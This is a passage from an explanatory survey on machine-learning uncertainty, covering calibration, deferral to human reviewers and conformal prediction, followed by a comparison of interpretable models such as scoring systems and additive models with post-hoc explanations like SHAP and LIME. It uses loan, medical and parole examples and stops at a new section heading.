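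If the model chooses between two answers, the best $T$ for the 200 outputs is about 1.54. It lowers the scores of 0.9 to 0.81 and the scores of 0.6 to 0.57. The calibration error falls from 0.05 to about 0.02. Some error remains because $T$ changes all the scores, when only the high ones needed correcting. Platt scaling, an older method, multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, which is enough to calibrate both groups exactly.

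The extra number matters most for weak models. When there are two possible answers, temperature scaling can move a score of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it, so it can't correct a model whose stated confidence is always above 50% but whose accuracy is below 50%. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested the stated confidence of 11 small language models on two sets of questions and found that this limit applied in eight of the 22 combinations.

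*VOLTA* (2026) summarises later results, which are mixed. Some newer image networks are both accurate and well calibrated without any correction. But scores corrected by temperature or Platt scaling are less well calibrated than researchers reported. Binning can hide errors, since a bin shows no gap if half of its scores are too high and the other half too low by the same amount.

### Deferring the doubtful cases

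The simplest deferral rule sets a threshold $\theta$. The model's output stands if its score is at least $\theta$, and a person decides the case otherwise. Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases the model keeps, and risk is its error rate on those cases. If $g(x)$ is 1 when the model keeps case $x$ and 0 when it defers, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

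$$\text{coverage}=E[g(x)],\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{E[\ell\, g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

Without deferral, the model in the example is wrong on 60 of 200 outputs, a risk of 30% at 100% coverage. With a threshold of 0.7, it keeps only the 100 outputs scored 0.9 and gets 20 of them wrong, so the risk falls to 20% at 50% coverage.

Temperature scaling would not improve on this. It changes the two groups' scores to 0.81 and 0.57, and any threshold between them still defers the same 100 cases. Shen proves that a correction that keeps scores in the same order leaves every available combination of risk and coverage unchanged. With more than two answers, temperature scaling can reorder some cases, so the proof applies only approximately. Calibration helps the bank interpret a threshold of 0.7, but whether deferral reduces errors depends on how well the scores rank the cases.

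The 20% also excludes mistakes on the deferred cases. If reviewers get 25 of the 100 deferred cases wrong, the bank makes 20 + 25 = 45 mistakes in 200 decisions, or 22.5%. If they get more than 40 wrong, the bank would make fewer mistakes by keeping the model's answers. Trials are needed to measure how real reviewers perform, and *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions against treating the clinician as infallible.

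Reviews also cost money. If a wrong decision costs €1,000, perfect reviewers would save the bank €40,000 on the 100 deferred cases, so deferral saves money overall if each review costs less than €400. If reviewers are wrong a quarter of the time, the limit drops to €150. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, derive a break-even price of this kind that allows missed defaults and false alarms to have different costs.

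In the strict form of deferral, the model decides some cases without human review and passes the rest to people. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) treats this division of authority as the defining feature of systems that learn when to defer. Deciding cases without review may cause trouble for a lender in the EU under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. In a softer version, a person reviews every case and uses the score only to judge where to look more closely.

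### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction represents uncertainty as a set of possible answers instead of a number. It works with any model, including a badly calibrated one, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that it needs only minimal assumptions about the data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, which starts from cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on.

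With 500 such cases and a target of 90%, the procedure first computes 1 minus the softmax score of the correct answer for each case, so a large number means the model did badly. It then sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and sets $\hat q$ to the 451st, because 0.9 × 501, rounded up, is 451. For a new case, it includes every answer whose softmax score is at least $1-\hat q$.

If $\hat q$ were 0.7, the set would include every answer with a score of 0.3 or more. For Tiwari's applicant, with a 0.61 probability of default and 0.39 of repayment, the set would contain both answers. For an applicant with a 0.25 probability of default, it would contain only "repay". Singh and colleagues use these sets in a deferral rule, under which the system decides the case if the set contains exactly one answer and hands it to a person if the set contains both or neither.

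The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the 500, its number is equally likely to land in any of the 501 places in the combined order. The set contains the correct answer if that number lands in the first 451 places, and the chance of this is at least 451/501, or just over 90%. A poor model gives larger, less helpful sets, but they still contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time.

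Researchers also call this 90% "coverage", but the word means something different in deferral. Suppose the sets for the 100 outputs scored 0.9 contain one answer each, and the sets for the 100 scored 0.6 contain both. Then 80 of the first 100 sets and all of the second 100 contain the right answer, which is 90% overall, but the model is still wrong on 20% of the cases it decides.

The 90% is also an average over everyone. Singh and colleagues tested the method on 15 datasets where one outcome was rarer than the other, including credit default, fraud and hospital records. On the most imbalanced data, the sets met the overall target but contained the correct answer for fewer than 1% of the rare cases. In their fraud data, for example, only 0.17% of cases are fraudulent, so sets containing only "not fraud" would be right 99.83% of the time. Computing a separate $\hat q$ for each outcome raised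 coverage of the rare outcome by 61.7 percentage points on average. A bank that uses conformal sets to catch defaults would need this version, even if it sends more cases to reviewers.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A bank may want a guarantee that, for instance, at most 20% of the decisions the model makes itself are wrong. Choosing the threshold that gave 20% errors on past cases isn't enough, because the model may have done well on those cases by chance. Liu and Du set their thresholds this way, aiming for 10% errors. In a simulated test of 1,512 decisions, fixed pricing rules sent 42.5% to a manager, the system settled 38.0% by itself, and the remaining 19.5% went to the salesperson. Of the decisions about committing to a price that the system settled by itself, 10.6% were wrong.

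A safer method allows for luck. For a given threshold, count the past cases the model would have kept, $n$, and its errors among them, $k$. Then find the error rate $b$ at which there would be only a small chance $\delta$ of seeing $k$ errors or fewer:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta$$

The bank can then say, with confidence $1-\delta$, that the true error rate is at most $b$. With 20 errors in 100 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, $b$ is about 28%, so the bank in the example above cannot promise an error rate of at most 20% at that confidence level. With 200 errors in 1,000 cases, $b$ would be about 22%.

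This works for one threshold fixed in advance. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the method needs a correction. Shen divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tried. Angelopoulos and Bates start with the strictest threshold and relax it step by step, stopping before $b$ first exceeds the target. If no threshold passes, the model should defer every case.

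Confidence thresholds can work well when there is plenty of data to set them. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 images to set a threshold for a network that was wrong on about 6.5% of small pictures. They asked for an error rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% confidence. The network classified 78.6% of new pictures and was wrong on 0.92% of those. Shen had only 200 questions per task to set thresholds for the small language models. Three of the 22 combinations of model and task qualified at a 20% error limit, and none at 10%. Even a model that got only about 8% of school science questions wrong failed the 10% limit, because 200 questions were too few to rule out a higher error rate.

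All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Guarantees for thresholds usually assume that cases are drawn independently from one unchanging population. Those for conformal sets need a slightly weaker assumption called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* points out that moving a system to a new hospital puts these assumptions in doubt, and recommends testing at outside sites before fixing the threshold.

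Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how much a conformal set's guarantee can weaken when new cases differ from old ones. If the probability of any event differs by up to 5 percentage points between the old cases and the new one, a 90% guarantee can fall to about 80%. Nobody knows the size of the change in advance, so developers recalibrate on recent cases. This worked well for temperature forecasts, where the outcome is known the next day. Lenders can't recalibrate so quickly, because they learn outcomes late and never learn them for applicants they refuse.

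## The case for models that can be read as a whole

A bank can test its model's confidence scores on thousands of past loans and still not know how the model calculates them. A reviewer who can read the whole model can see how it treats every kind of applicant.

### Rudin's argument, premise by premise

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the black box on every case, the bank could use the explanation as its model and discard the black box. So an explanation too simple to replace the model must differ from it on some cases.

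That holds for any explanation meant to reproduce all of the model's outputs. A local explanation can avoid being wrong by covering fewer cases. For example, the anchor "high income" was right about every applicant it covered, but it didn't apply to people with low income. It follows from logic alone that an explanation simpler than the model either gets some cases wrong or leaves them out.

Her next premise is that a reviewer can't tell which explanations are wrong. She argues that if explanations match the model 90% of the time and nobody knows which 10% are wrong, nobody can rely on any of them. This premise is empirical and only partly true. Software can easily check whether an explanation and a model give the same output for the case at hand, but it is much harder to notice when they agree for different reasons.

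Rudin's example is COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model, found that race had some weight even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But Rudin thinks COMPAS is probably not linear. Black defendants in the Florida data were younger and had more prior offences, so race could pick up nonlinear effects of age and criminal history that a linear model misses. When she and her colleagues predicted COMPAS scores with more flexible methods, leaving out race made little difference. Neither analysis can settle whether COMPAS depends on race, because the company that makes it keeps the formula secret.

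A readable model, by contrast, is its own explanation. This is true by definition if people can follow the model, which has to be tested. Whether developers should prefer such models also depends on how well the models predict. Rudin believes they usually predict as well as black boxes when the data are a table of meaningful facts, but other researchers dispute this.

She adds a practical argument about information that reviewers have but the model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to consider themselves. A judge who doesn't know this may assume that the score already includes it. Anyone who could read the formula would see that it was missing.

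### Scoring systems

The simplest readable models add up points for a few facts. Criminologists have used such scoring systems since the 1920s, and doctors have designed hundreds by hand. An algorithm produced the one below, 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk that a critically ill patient will have a seizure. Five of its six items come from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity.

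| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of fast rhythmic activity | 2 |
| Any of three listed periodic or rhythmic patterns | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Fast or sharp activity on top of a listed pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | under 5% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

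Suppose a patient has had a seizure before, and the EEG shows isolated spikes and one of the listed patterns, repeating once per second with no other activity superimposed. The total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the risk is 50%. If the neurologist then decides that the spikes came from a loose electrode, the total falls to 2 and the risk to 26.9%. The neurologist can work this out at the bedside without a counterfactual search.

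Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, give the usual monitoring advice, which is at least one hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1, and 24 hours for anything higher. They also tested the score on 670 short recordings from a hospital in Taiwan, although its designers had meant it for continuous monitoring. Of the 218 recordings that scored 1, 12.0% preceded a seizure, almost exactly the predicted rate. All five recordings that scored 4 or more also preceded a seizure, but that is a very small sample.

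The percentages in the table follow the formula $1/(1+e^{3-s})$, where $s$ is the total. To choose the items and their points, a program called RiskSLIM looks for whole numbers $b_j$ between −10 and 10 that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Bigl(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_jx_{ij}}\Bigr)+C\cdot(\text{number of non-zero }b_j)$$

Here $x_{ij}$ records whether patient $i$ has finding $j$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient had a seizure and −1 if not. A constant term, which is 3 in the formula above, sets the starting risk. The first part of the expression penalises the model for giving a low probability to what happened. The second adds a penalty of $C$ for every item on the list, which keeps the list short.

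Requiring whole numbers makes the problem much harder to solve. Rudin and colleagues show how the obvious shortcut, fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding the weights, can fail. Rounding turns weights of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30 and a long tail of smaller ones into 5, 6 and zeros, even though the small weights together may have mattered a good deal. Ustun and Rudin add in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) that rounding can spoil calibration in ways that are difficult to repair. RiskSLIM searches the whole-number solutions directly, which in 2021 could take an hour for a few thousand cases and some tens of variables. A later program, described in *FasterRisk* (2022), finds a collection of good scoring systems within minutes, and experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them.

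### Rule lists and decision trees

Scoring systems work badly when facts matter only in combination, because each item adds the same number of points regardless of the others. Rule lists and decision trees can handle combinations. In a rule list, the first rule that fits a case decides it, while in a decision tree, each answer determines the next question.

CORELS, the algorithm behind the three-rule list for predicting arrest, minimises the share of training cases a rule list gets wrong plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a three-rule list that is wrong on 34% of cases has a total of 0.37. A fourth rule that reduces the errors to 33.5% would raise the total to 0.375, so CORELS would leave it out.

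There are too many possible rule lists to try one by one, but CORELS can rule out large groups of them. Once an early rule has decided a case, no later rule can change the result. So if the mistakes made by the first few rules, plus the penalty for using those rules, already exceed the lowest total found, CORELS can discard every list that starts with them. With this and other shortcuts, it found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

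Most programs for building trees use a quicker method. CART, from 1984, picks the question that helps most at the first step, then the best question for each branch, and never revises an earlier choice. It can therefore miss facts that are useful only together. Rudin and colleagues compare it with GOSDT, a newer program that searches for the best balance of accuracy and size. On a standard test problem, CART produced a tree with 16 end points that was right on 69% of new cases. GOSDT's tree had nine end points and was right on 73%. So a poor result from a CART tree doesn't show that readable trees are poor models. But GOSDT's search takes more computation, and as of 2021 it could handle only thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no variables within about ten minutes.

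### Additive models

All the models so far divide a measurement such as age into a few bands, which can waste information. A generalized additive model instead draws a curve for each feature and adds up the heights:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

The left side is the log-odds of the predicted probability $p$, $\beta_0$ is a starting value and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. Each curve depends on only one feature, so a reader can look at the curves one at a time.

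The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) explains how it works. The program fits a very small decision tree that uses only one feature, such as age, to reduce the model's current errors, and adds the result to that feature's curve. It does the same for each of the other features in turn, then repeats this cycle many times. It runs the whole process on different samples of the data and averages the curves. Each finished curve is a table in which the program looks up a number.

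EBMs can also include pairs of features, shown as heat maps. Caruana, Lou and colleagues used this kind of model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) to predict pneumonia deaths from 46 features. The program kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole model consists of 56 graphs.

About one patient in ten died, which corresponds to a starting value of roughly −2.2. An age of 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If a patient's other features add nothing, the total is −0.85, or a 30% risk of death. These contributions are the numbers the model itself adds up, unlike SHAP values.

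### Asthma and pneumonia

The most famous argument for readable models had already come from the same pneumonia data. In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large American project tried to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset, a network had a 0.86 chance of rating a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

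One team was also testing a program that learned rules from data, and it learned the strange rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real. Doctors considered these patients so vulnerable that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner. Early and aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

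A hospital that used the prediction to decide on admission could have sent asthmatics home, depriving them of the care that had kept them alive. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had received the same care, so their low predicted risk would have been accurate and well calibrated. Caruana points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) that the model is good for a health insurer, who wants to know what happens to patients under the usual treatment. It needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose the treatment.

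The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried that it might have learned other patterns that nobody knew about. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive care, the network might have classed them as low-risk too. The project therefore chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate. The regression's weight for asthma was also wrong, but anyone could see it and change it.

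Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues' additive model learned the asthma pattern again. Its graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons. The earlier project had missed both patterns. Developers can delete or redraw such a graph, but a readable model is safe only if its readers know enough to recognise a bad pattern. Deleting the asthma graph may not be enough, since a related feature, such as lung disease, can carry some of the same effect.

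Explanations of single cases might well have exposed the asthma rule. A doctor who saw asthma listed as lowering risk next to advice to send an asthmatic home would probably have objected. Rudin likewise thinks that even an explained black box would have revealed the flaw in the x-ray network that relied on the word "portable".

Local explanations would reveal the asthma pattern only if an asthmatic patient were among the cases explained, asthma made the short list of features, and the method attributed the effect to asthma rather than to something correlated with it. A large collection of explanations makes the first two more likely. With a rarer illness, reviewers might not see the pattern until a patient who had it arrived. A team with 56 graphs can check all of them before the hospital uses the model to treat anyone.

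### A wrong answer on a parole form

In 2016 the New York parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high COMPAS score. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that the official who filled in his assessment had ticked "yes" on one question when the answer was "no". Rodríguez could prove the mistake, but he couldn't calculate how much it had changed his score because the company that makes COMPAS kept the weights secret.

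Rodríguez estimated the importance of question 19 by comparing his results with those of other prisoners with similar backgrounds, who let him see theirs. One man's answers matched his on everything except that question, and Rodríguez concluded that this answer was "changing everything". According to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), he still couldn't get anyone to correct the score. He went back to the board with it the following year, and this time the board released him.

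With a short scoring system, he could have crossed out the wrong answer, subtracted its points and shown the board the new total. Shorter forms also leave less room for error. If officials get 1% of answers wrong, a form with 130 questions has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, while a form with six has a 6% chance. (Rudin uses the 1% as an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real rate.)

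But the case is a weaker argument against post-hoc explanation than it first looks. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, not because it is too complicated. Rerunning the program with the right answer would have solved Rodríguez's immediate problem, and that can be done with any model, however complicated, if its owner cooperates. With a readable public model, he wouldn't have needed the owner's help. Fordham Law News (2023) reported that New York's board was still using COMPAS in 2023, when the law professor Martha Rayner criticised its secrecy.

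A model's inputs can be unfair even if people can check them. A 2024 Louisiana law lets prisoners ask for parole only if a program called TIGER rates them low-risk. ProPublica reported that Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old, lost his chance at a parole hearing because TIGER rated him moderate-risk. He said prisoners had no idea how the scores worked. Most of the inputs are facts about the past, such as age at first arrest. If the formula were readable, Alexander could check those facts, but nothing he did in prison would change them.

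### Models that are too long to read

One objection is that a model can be of a readable type and still be too long for anyone to read. Caruana and colleagues built an additive model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients, which amounts to a local explanation, though an exact one. For a patient with a 93% risk, the top four terms all counted earlier hospital stays. A pattern as dangerous as the asthma rule could go unnoticed among the other terms. The researchers suggest sorting the terms by importance, and one of their measures is the most that a term can change any patient's risk. Sorting by that measure would at least move up the terms that greatly affect a few patients.

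Rudin answers that some long models make decisions that can be explained briefly. A lender might refuse anyone who meets any of several hundred conditions, such as "at least four bad past trades". A refused applicant needs to see only one condition she met, because that condition fully explains the refusal. But if she fixes it, another may still rule her out, so the lender should probably show her all the conditions she met.

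Developers can also shorten the model and then use the short version. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with an equation that predicted loan defaults by multiplying powers of 42 features. The equation was fully visible, but few people could have made sense of it. They cut it to about seven features, and its score for picking out defaulters fell only from 0.886 to 0.885, where guessing would get about 0.10. The short version also makes it obvious that the model relies on payments the borrower has already made, so a bank couldn't use it for new applications.

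Turning the equation into a points system lowered the score much more, to 0.329. That result is weak evidence about scoring systems in general, because Lumadjeng and colleagues simply split each feature at its median. RiskSLIM would have chosen the items and points to fit the data.

### Definitions and gaming

Critics also point out that researchers have no agreed measure of interpretability. Rudin concedes this and argues that there can't be one, because a doctor who must memorise a score needs something different from a radiologist who compares images. She and her colleagues reply that accuracy has no single measure either, and that developers choose one that suits the task. The comparison is only partly fair, because anyone with a record of outcomes can calculate a measure of accuracy, while finding out whether people understand a model requires testing people. Rudin's definition includes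 any model whose form developers have restricted so that it is "useful to someone", which is loose enough to admit almost any model. This matters for her proposed ban on some black boxes, because a regulator would have to decide which models count as interpretable.

The remaining worry is that people will game rules they can read. Rudin replies that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed. If a lender rewards applicants for paying off debt, and those who do so are more likely to repay, the lender should want them to know the rule. People also can't change their age, which the three-rule list for predicting arrest uses. Rudin's reply seems right for much of lending and medicine, but not for fraud. One of Lumadjeng and colleagues' rules predicts fraud when many accounts share an internet address or a device. A fraudster who read it could use a different device for each account and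 still commit fraud.

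## What a local explanation reveals about the model

A reviewer who sees only a local explanation has to guess how far it applies to other cases, and in the loan example that guess can be badly wrong.

### Two models with the same explanation

Model A is the lender's original model. Suppose another lender uses Model B, which scores applicants with both high income and low debt at 0.8, those with only one of these advantages at 0.3, and those with neither at 0.6. As before, the four types are equally common and a score of 0.45 is enough for approval.

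| Income | Debt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.8, approved | 0.8, approved |
| High | High | 0.5, approved | 0.3, refused |
| Low | Low | 0.5, approved | 0.3, refused |
| Low | High | 0.2, refused | 0.6, approved |

Both models have an average score of 0.5. For the applicant with both advantages, revealing the high income raises Model B's expected score from 0.5 to 0.55, the average of 0.8 and 0.3. Revealing the low debt then raises it to 0.8. In the other order, debt accounts for the small step and income for the large one, so income's SHAP value is

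$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12(0.55-0.5)+\tfrac12(0.8-0.55)=0.15$$

Debt also gets 0.15, so the values are exactly the same as Model A's. An officer who sees a score of 0.8, with +0.15 for income and +0.15 for debt, can't tell which model is running, even though the two models give different decisions for every other type of applicant.

Many other models give the same explanation. Let $b$ be the score for applicants with exactly one advantage. Any model that scores applicants with both advantages at 0.8 and those with neither at $1.2-2b$ gives the same two SHAP values, for any $b$ from 0.1 to 0.6. The officer learns that the average score is 0.5 and that the two types of applicant with one advantage get the same score, but that isn't enough to work out the decision on anyone else.

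Some other types of explanation would distinguish these two models. High income is a perfect anchor for Model A, whereas Model B refuses half the people with high income. The counterfactuals also differ, because Model A would refuse the loan only if the applicant lost both advantages, while Model B would refuse it if the applicant lost either one. The officer could also tell the models apart using SHAP if she saw explanations for all four types of applicant. So the example illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that local explanations in general fail to show how a model treats other people.

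### What counts as informative

The general result comes from the November 2026 version of a paper by Günther and colleagues. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all models that fit what a reviewer knows before seeing an explanation, such as that the model is a decision tree of unknown size. The score for applicant $x_0$ narrows this set to $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, the models that give $x_0$ that score. The explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$, the models that would also have produced the same explanation.

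The explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample $S$ of other cases,

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

Here $\mathcal F|_S$ means every combination of scores that models in $\mathcal F$ could give the people in the sample. The condition requires some chance that the explanation rules out a combination that was possible before. This is easy to meet, and the SHAP values in the loan example meet it because they rule out every model that gives different scores to the two types with one advantage.

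Günther and colleagues could have set an even weaker requirement, that the explanation rule out at least one model, but they give an example of why that would be too weak. A decision tree's score is flat between its cut-offs, so its gradient (how much the score responds to a tiny change in each feature) is almost always zero. For an applicant who earns £30,000, a zero gradient rules out trees with a cut-off at exactly £30,000. But a tree with a cut-off a penny higher is still possible, and it can score everyone else in the sample the same way as a tree that was ruled out.

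The answer depends on how much the reviewer knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | A smooth function whose slope is limited and can't change quickly |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
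| Anchor with 100% precision | | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any smooth function | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | | A tree of any depth, or any smooth function |

The proof for gradients works by bending any smooth model in a tiny region around the applicant until it has the desired slope there. If the region is small enough, everyone else in the sample keeps the same score. This works even on models that are almost straight lines, with wiggles too small to matter for any decision. It fails when the slope can't change quickly, because the bend then spreads far enough to change other people's scores.

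SHAP values reveal more about the model, but still leave much of it undetermined. An applicant's SHAP values depend on the average score and on the scores of real or hypothetical people who exactly match the applicant on at least one feature. If the bank records income and debt to the penny, a random sample is unlikely to contain such a person. A deep enough tree could then assign any scores to the people in the sample and still produce the applicant's SHAP values.

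A limit on depth removes that freedom. A tree with at most $K$ levels has at most $2^K$ end points, so it can't give a different score to each person in a sample larger than that. Three levels allow eight end points, and twenty allow more than a million. A reviewer who knows only that a tree has at most twenty levels might therefore learn almost nothing from an explanation that is informative by this definition. Günther and colleagues leave open how much information an explanation carries.

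One of their results concerns additive models, which add up one curve per feature. SHAP recovers the exact height of each curve at the applicant's own value, measured from the average. But if the curves can jump freely, the height at age 85 can't be inferred from the height at age 86, even though the model is interpretable and the explanation is exact. Someone with the graph of the age curve can see both heights.

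An anchor with 95% precision has the same weakness, because the reviewer doesn't know where the exceptions are. The people in any particular sample could all be among the 5%. With 100% precision, the reviewer knows the decision for everyone the rule covers. If a counterfactual is certain to be the nearest, everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is gets the same decision as the applicant. But the search programs used in practice look for a close counterfactual and don't guarantee that it is the nearest.

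### What reviewers can conclude

Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, provided that they don't overlap). The theorem is about what a reviewer can rule out with certainty when the model could be anything in a very large class, so it doesn't contradict the work of Lundberg's and Lapuschkin's teams, who found real patterns in large collections of explanations. Trained models are usually much more regular than the worst case, so a pattern in thousands of explanations is good evidence about the model, though not proof. Günther and colleagues hope to extend their theory to conclusions that are only probable.

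They think local explanations have some use. A developer looking for bugs can treat an explanation as a hint and test it, and loses little if the hint is wrong. But if a loan officer reads "income +0.15" and concludes that another applicant with high income would also do well, the officer would be wrong under Model B whenever that applicant had high debt.

To remedy this, they suggest supplying facts about the model along with the explanation, such as a limit on its complexity or evidence that its output is stable for similar cases. This would help, but it gives up some of the original promise that local explanations work for any model. The simpler a model must be for its explanations to be informative, the closer it is to being readable without them.

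### No better than guessing

A positive attribution for income does not show that earning more would raise an applicant's score, though the applicant may assume it does. If income is the model's only feature, its SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score. An applicant who scores 0.6 when the average is 0.5 gets +0.1 for income, whether the score is rising or falling at that level of income.

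*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Second, if the model is a sum of separate feature effects, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its effect were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up a feature's gradients along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

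Suppose someone uses these attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score. Let sensitivity be the worst-case probability of recognising a falling score, and specificity the worst-case probability of recognising a rising one. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A method guaranteed to catch falling scores 80% of the time can be guaranteed to recognise rising ones at most 20% of the time. Guessing "falling" 80% of the time, without looking at the model, would do as well.

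The theorem assumes, first, that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the data defining the average include values outside the small range in question. Second, it assumes that the set of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, and for them the attributions give the right answer. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes its behaviour far away to give the attribution any chosen value.

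Bilodeau and colleagues show that a gradient reliably reveals how a smooth model responds to a small enough change. But that change may be smaller than the distance to the nearest other applicant, so the same gradient can be uninformative about other people, as Günther and colleagues show.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the failures allowed by the worst-case theorem occur in real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell and whether it responded strongly. They then checked whether the attributions would have predicted this. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but there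 was no way to know in advance which ones.

On images, every method performed close to the level of guessing. The test treated each pixel as a separate feature, which is stricter than how people use heat maps. A doctor looks at whether a region of the scan is bright and seldom cares about one pixel.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's reaction to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the model's output can't change too fast. Many questions about loans need far fewer runs. An officer who wants to know whether £5,000 more income would change the decision can raise the income by that amount and run the model once. Three extra runs would be enough to tell Model A from Model B.

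### Tests against a known answer

Researchers can test an explanation method on a readable model, where they know the true importance of each feature. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model described earlier, on a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. They then applied SHAP and LIME to the model as if it were a black box, and compared the resulting ranking of features with the true one.

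Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. Ignoring ties, 0.87 means that it put about 94% of pairs of features in the right order. With more samples, LIME levelled off at about 0.63, or 81% of pairs. Only about six of LIME's top ten features belonged in the true top ten.

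This tests local explanations only indirectly, because it compares rankings for the whole model. Errors on individual people can cancel out in an overall ranking, so explanations of single cases may be worse than these figures suggest. But some of the gap may come from different definitions of importance. For example, the model includes effects of pairs of features, and SHAP divides each effect between the two features.

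The test also shows that the methods disagree with each other, since both explained the same model and only one produced a ranking close to the truth. Günther and colleagues cite earlier studies that found widely different results from different explanation methods. Sometimes the difference is harmless, as with Model A, where LIME gives income 0.30 and SHAP gives it 0.15 because the two methods make different comparisons.

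Model B has no such simple conversion. If LIME weights all four types equally, it gives high income a weight of 0.10, which is the average of a gain of 0.50 for people with low debt and a loss of 0.30 for people with high debt. A straight-line formula accounts for only 11% of the variation in Model B's scores. A reviewer who saw that figure next to the weights would know not to rely on them. The SHAP values add up to the score exactly, so a reviewer who saw only those values would have no such warning.

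*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested heat maps by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, which destroys what the networks have learned. Some popular methods still produced much the same heat maps. Those maps may have looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects in the picture, but they couldn't have shown what the network had learned. Any heat map method should pass this simple test, although passing it doesn't show that its maps are faithful to the network.

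All of this assumes that whoever supplies the explanations is honest. Someone with a reason to mislead can make a model's explanations look harmless.

### The reasons a language model gives

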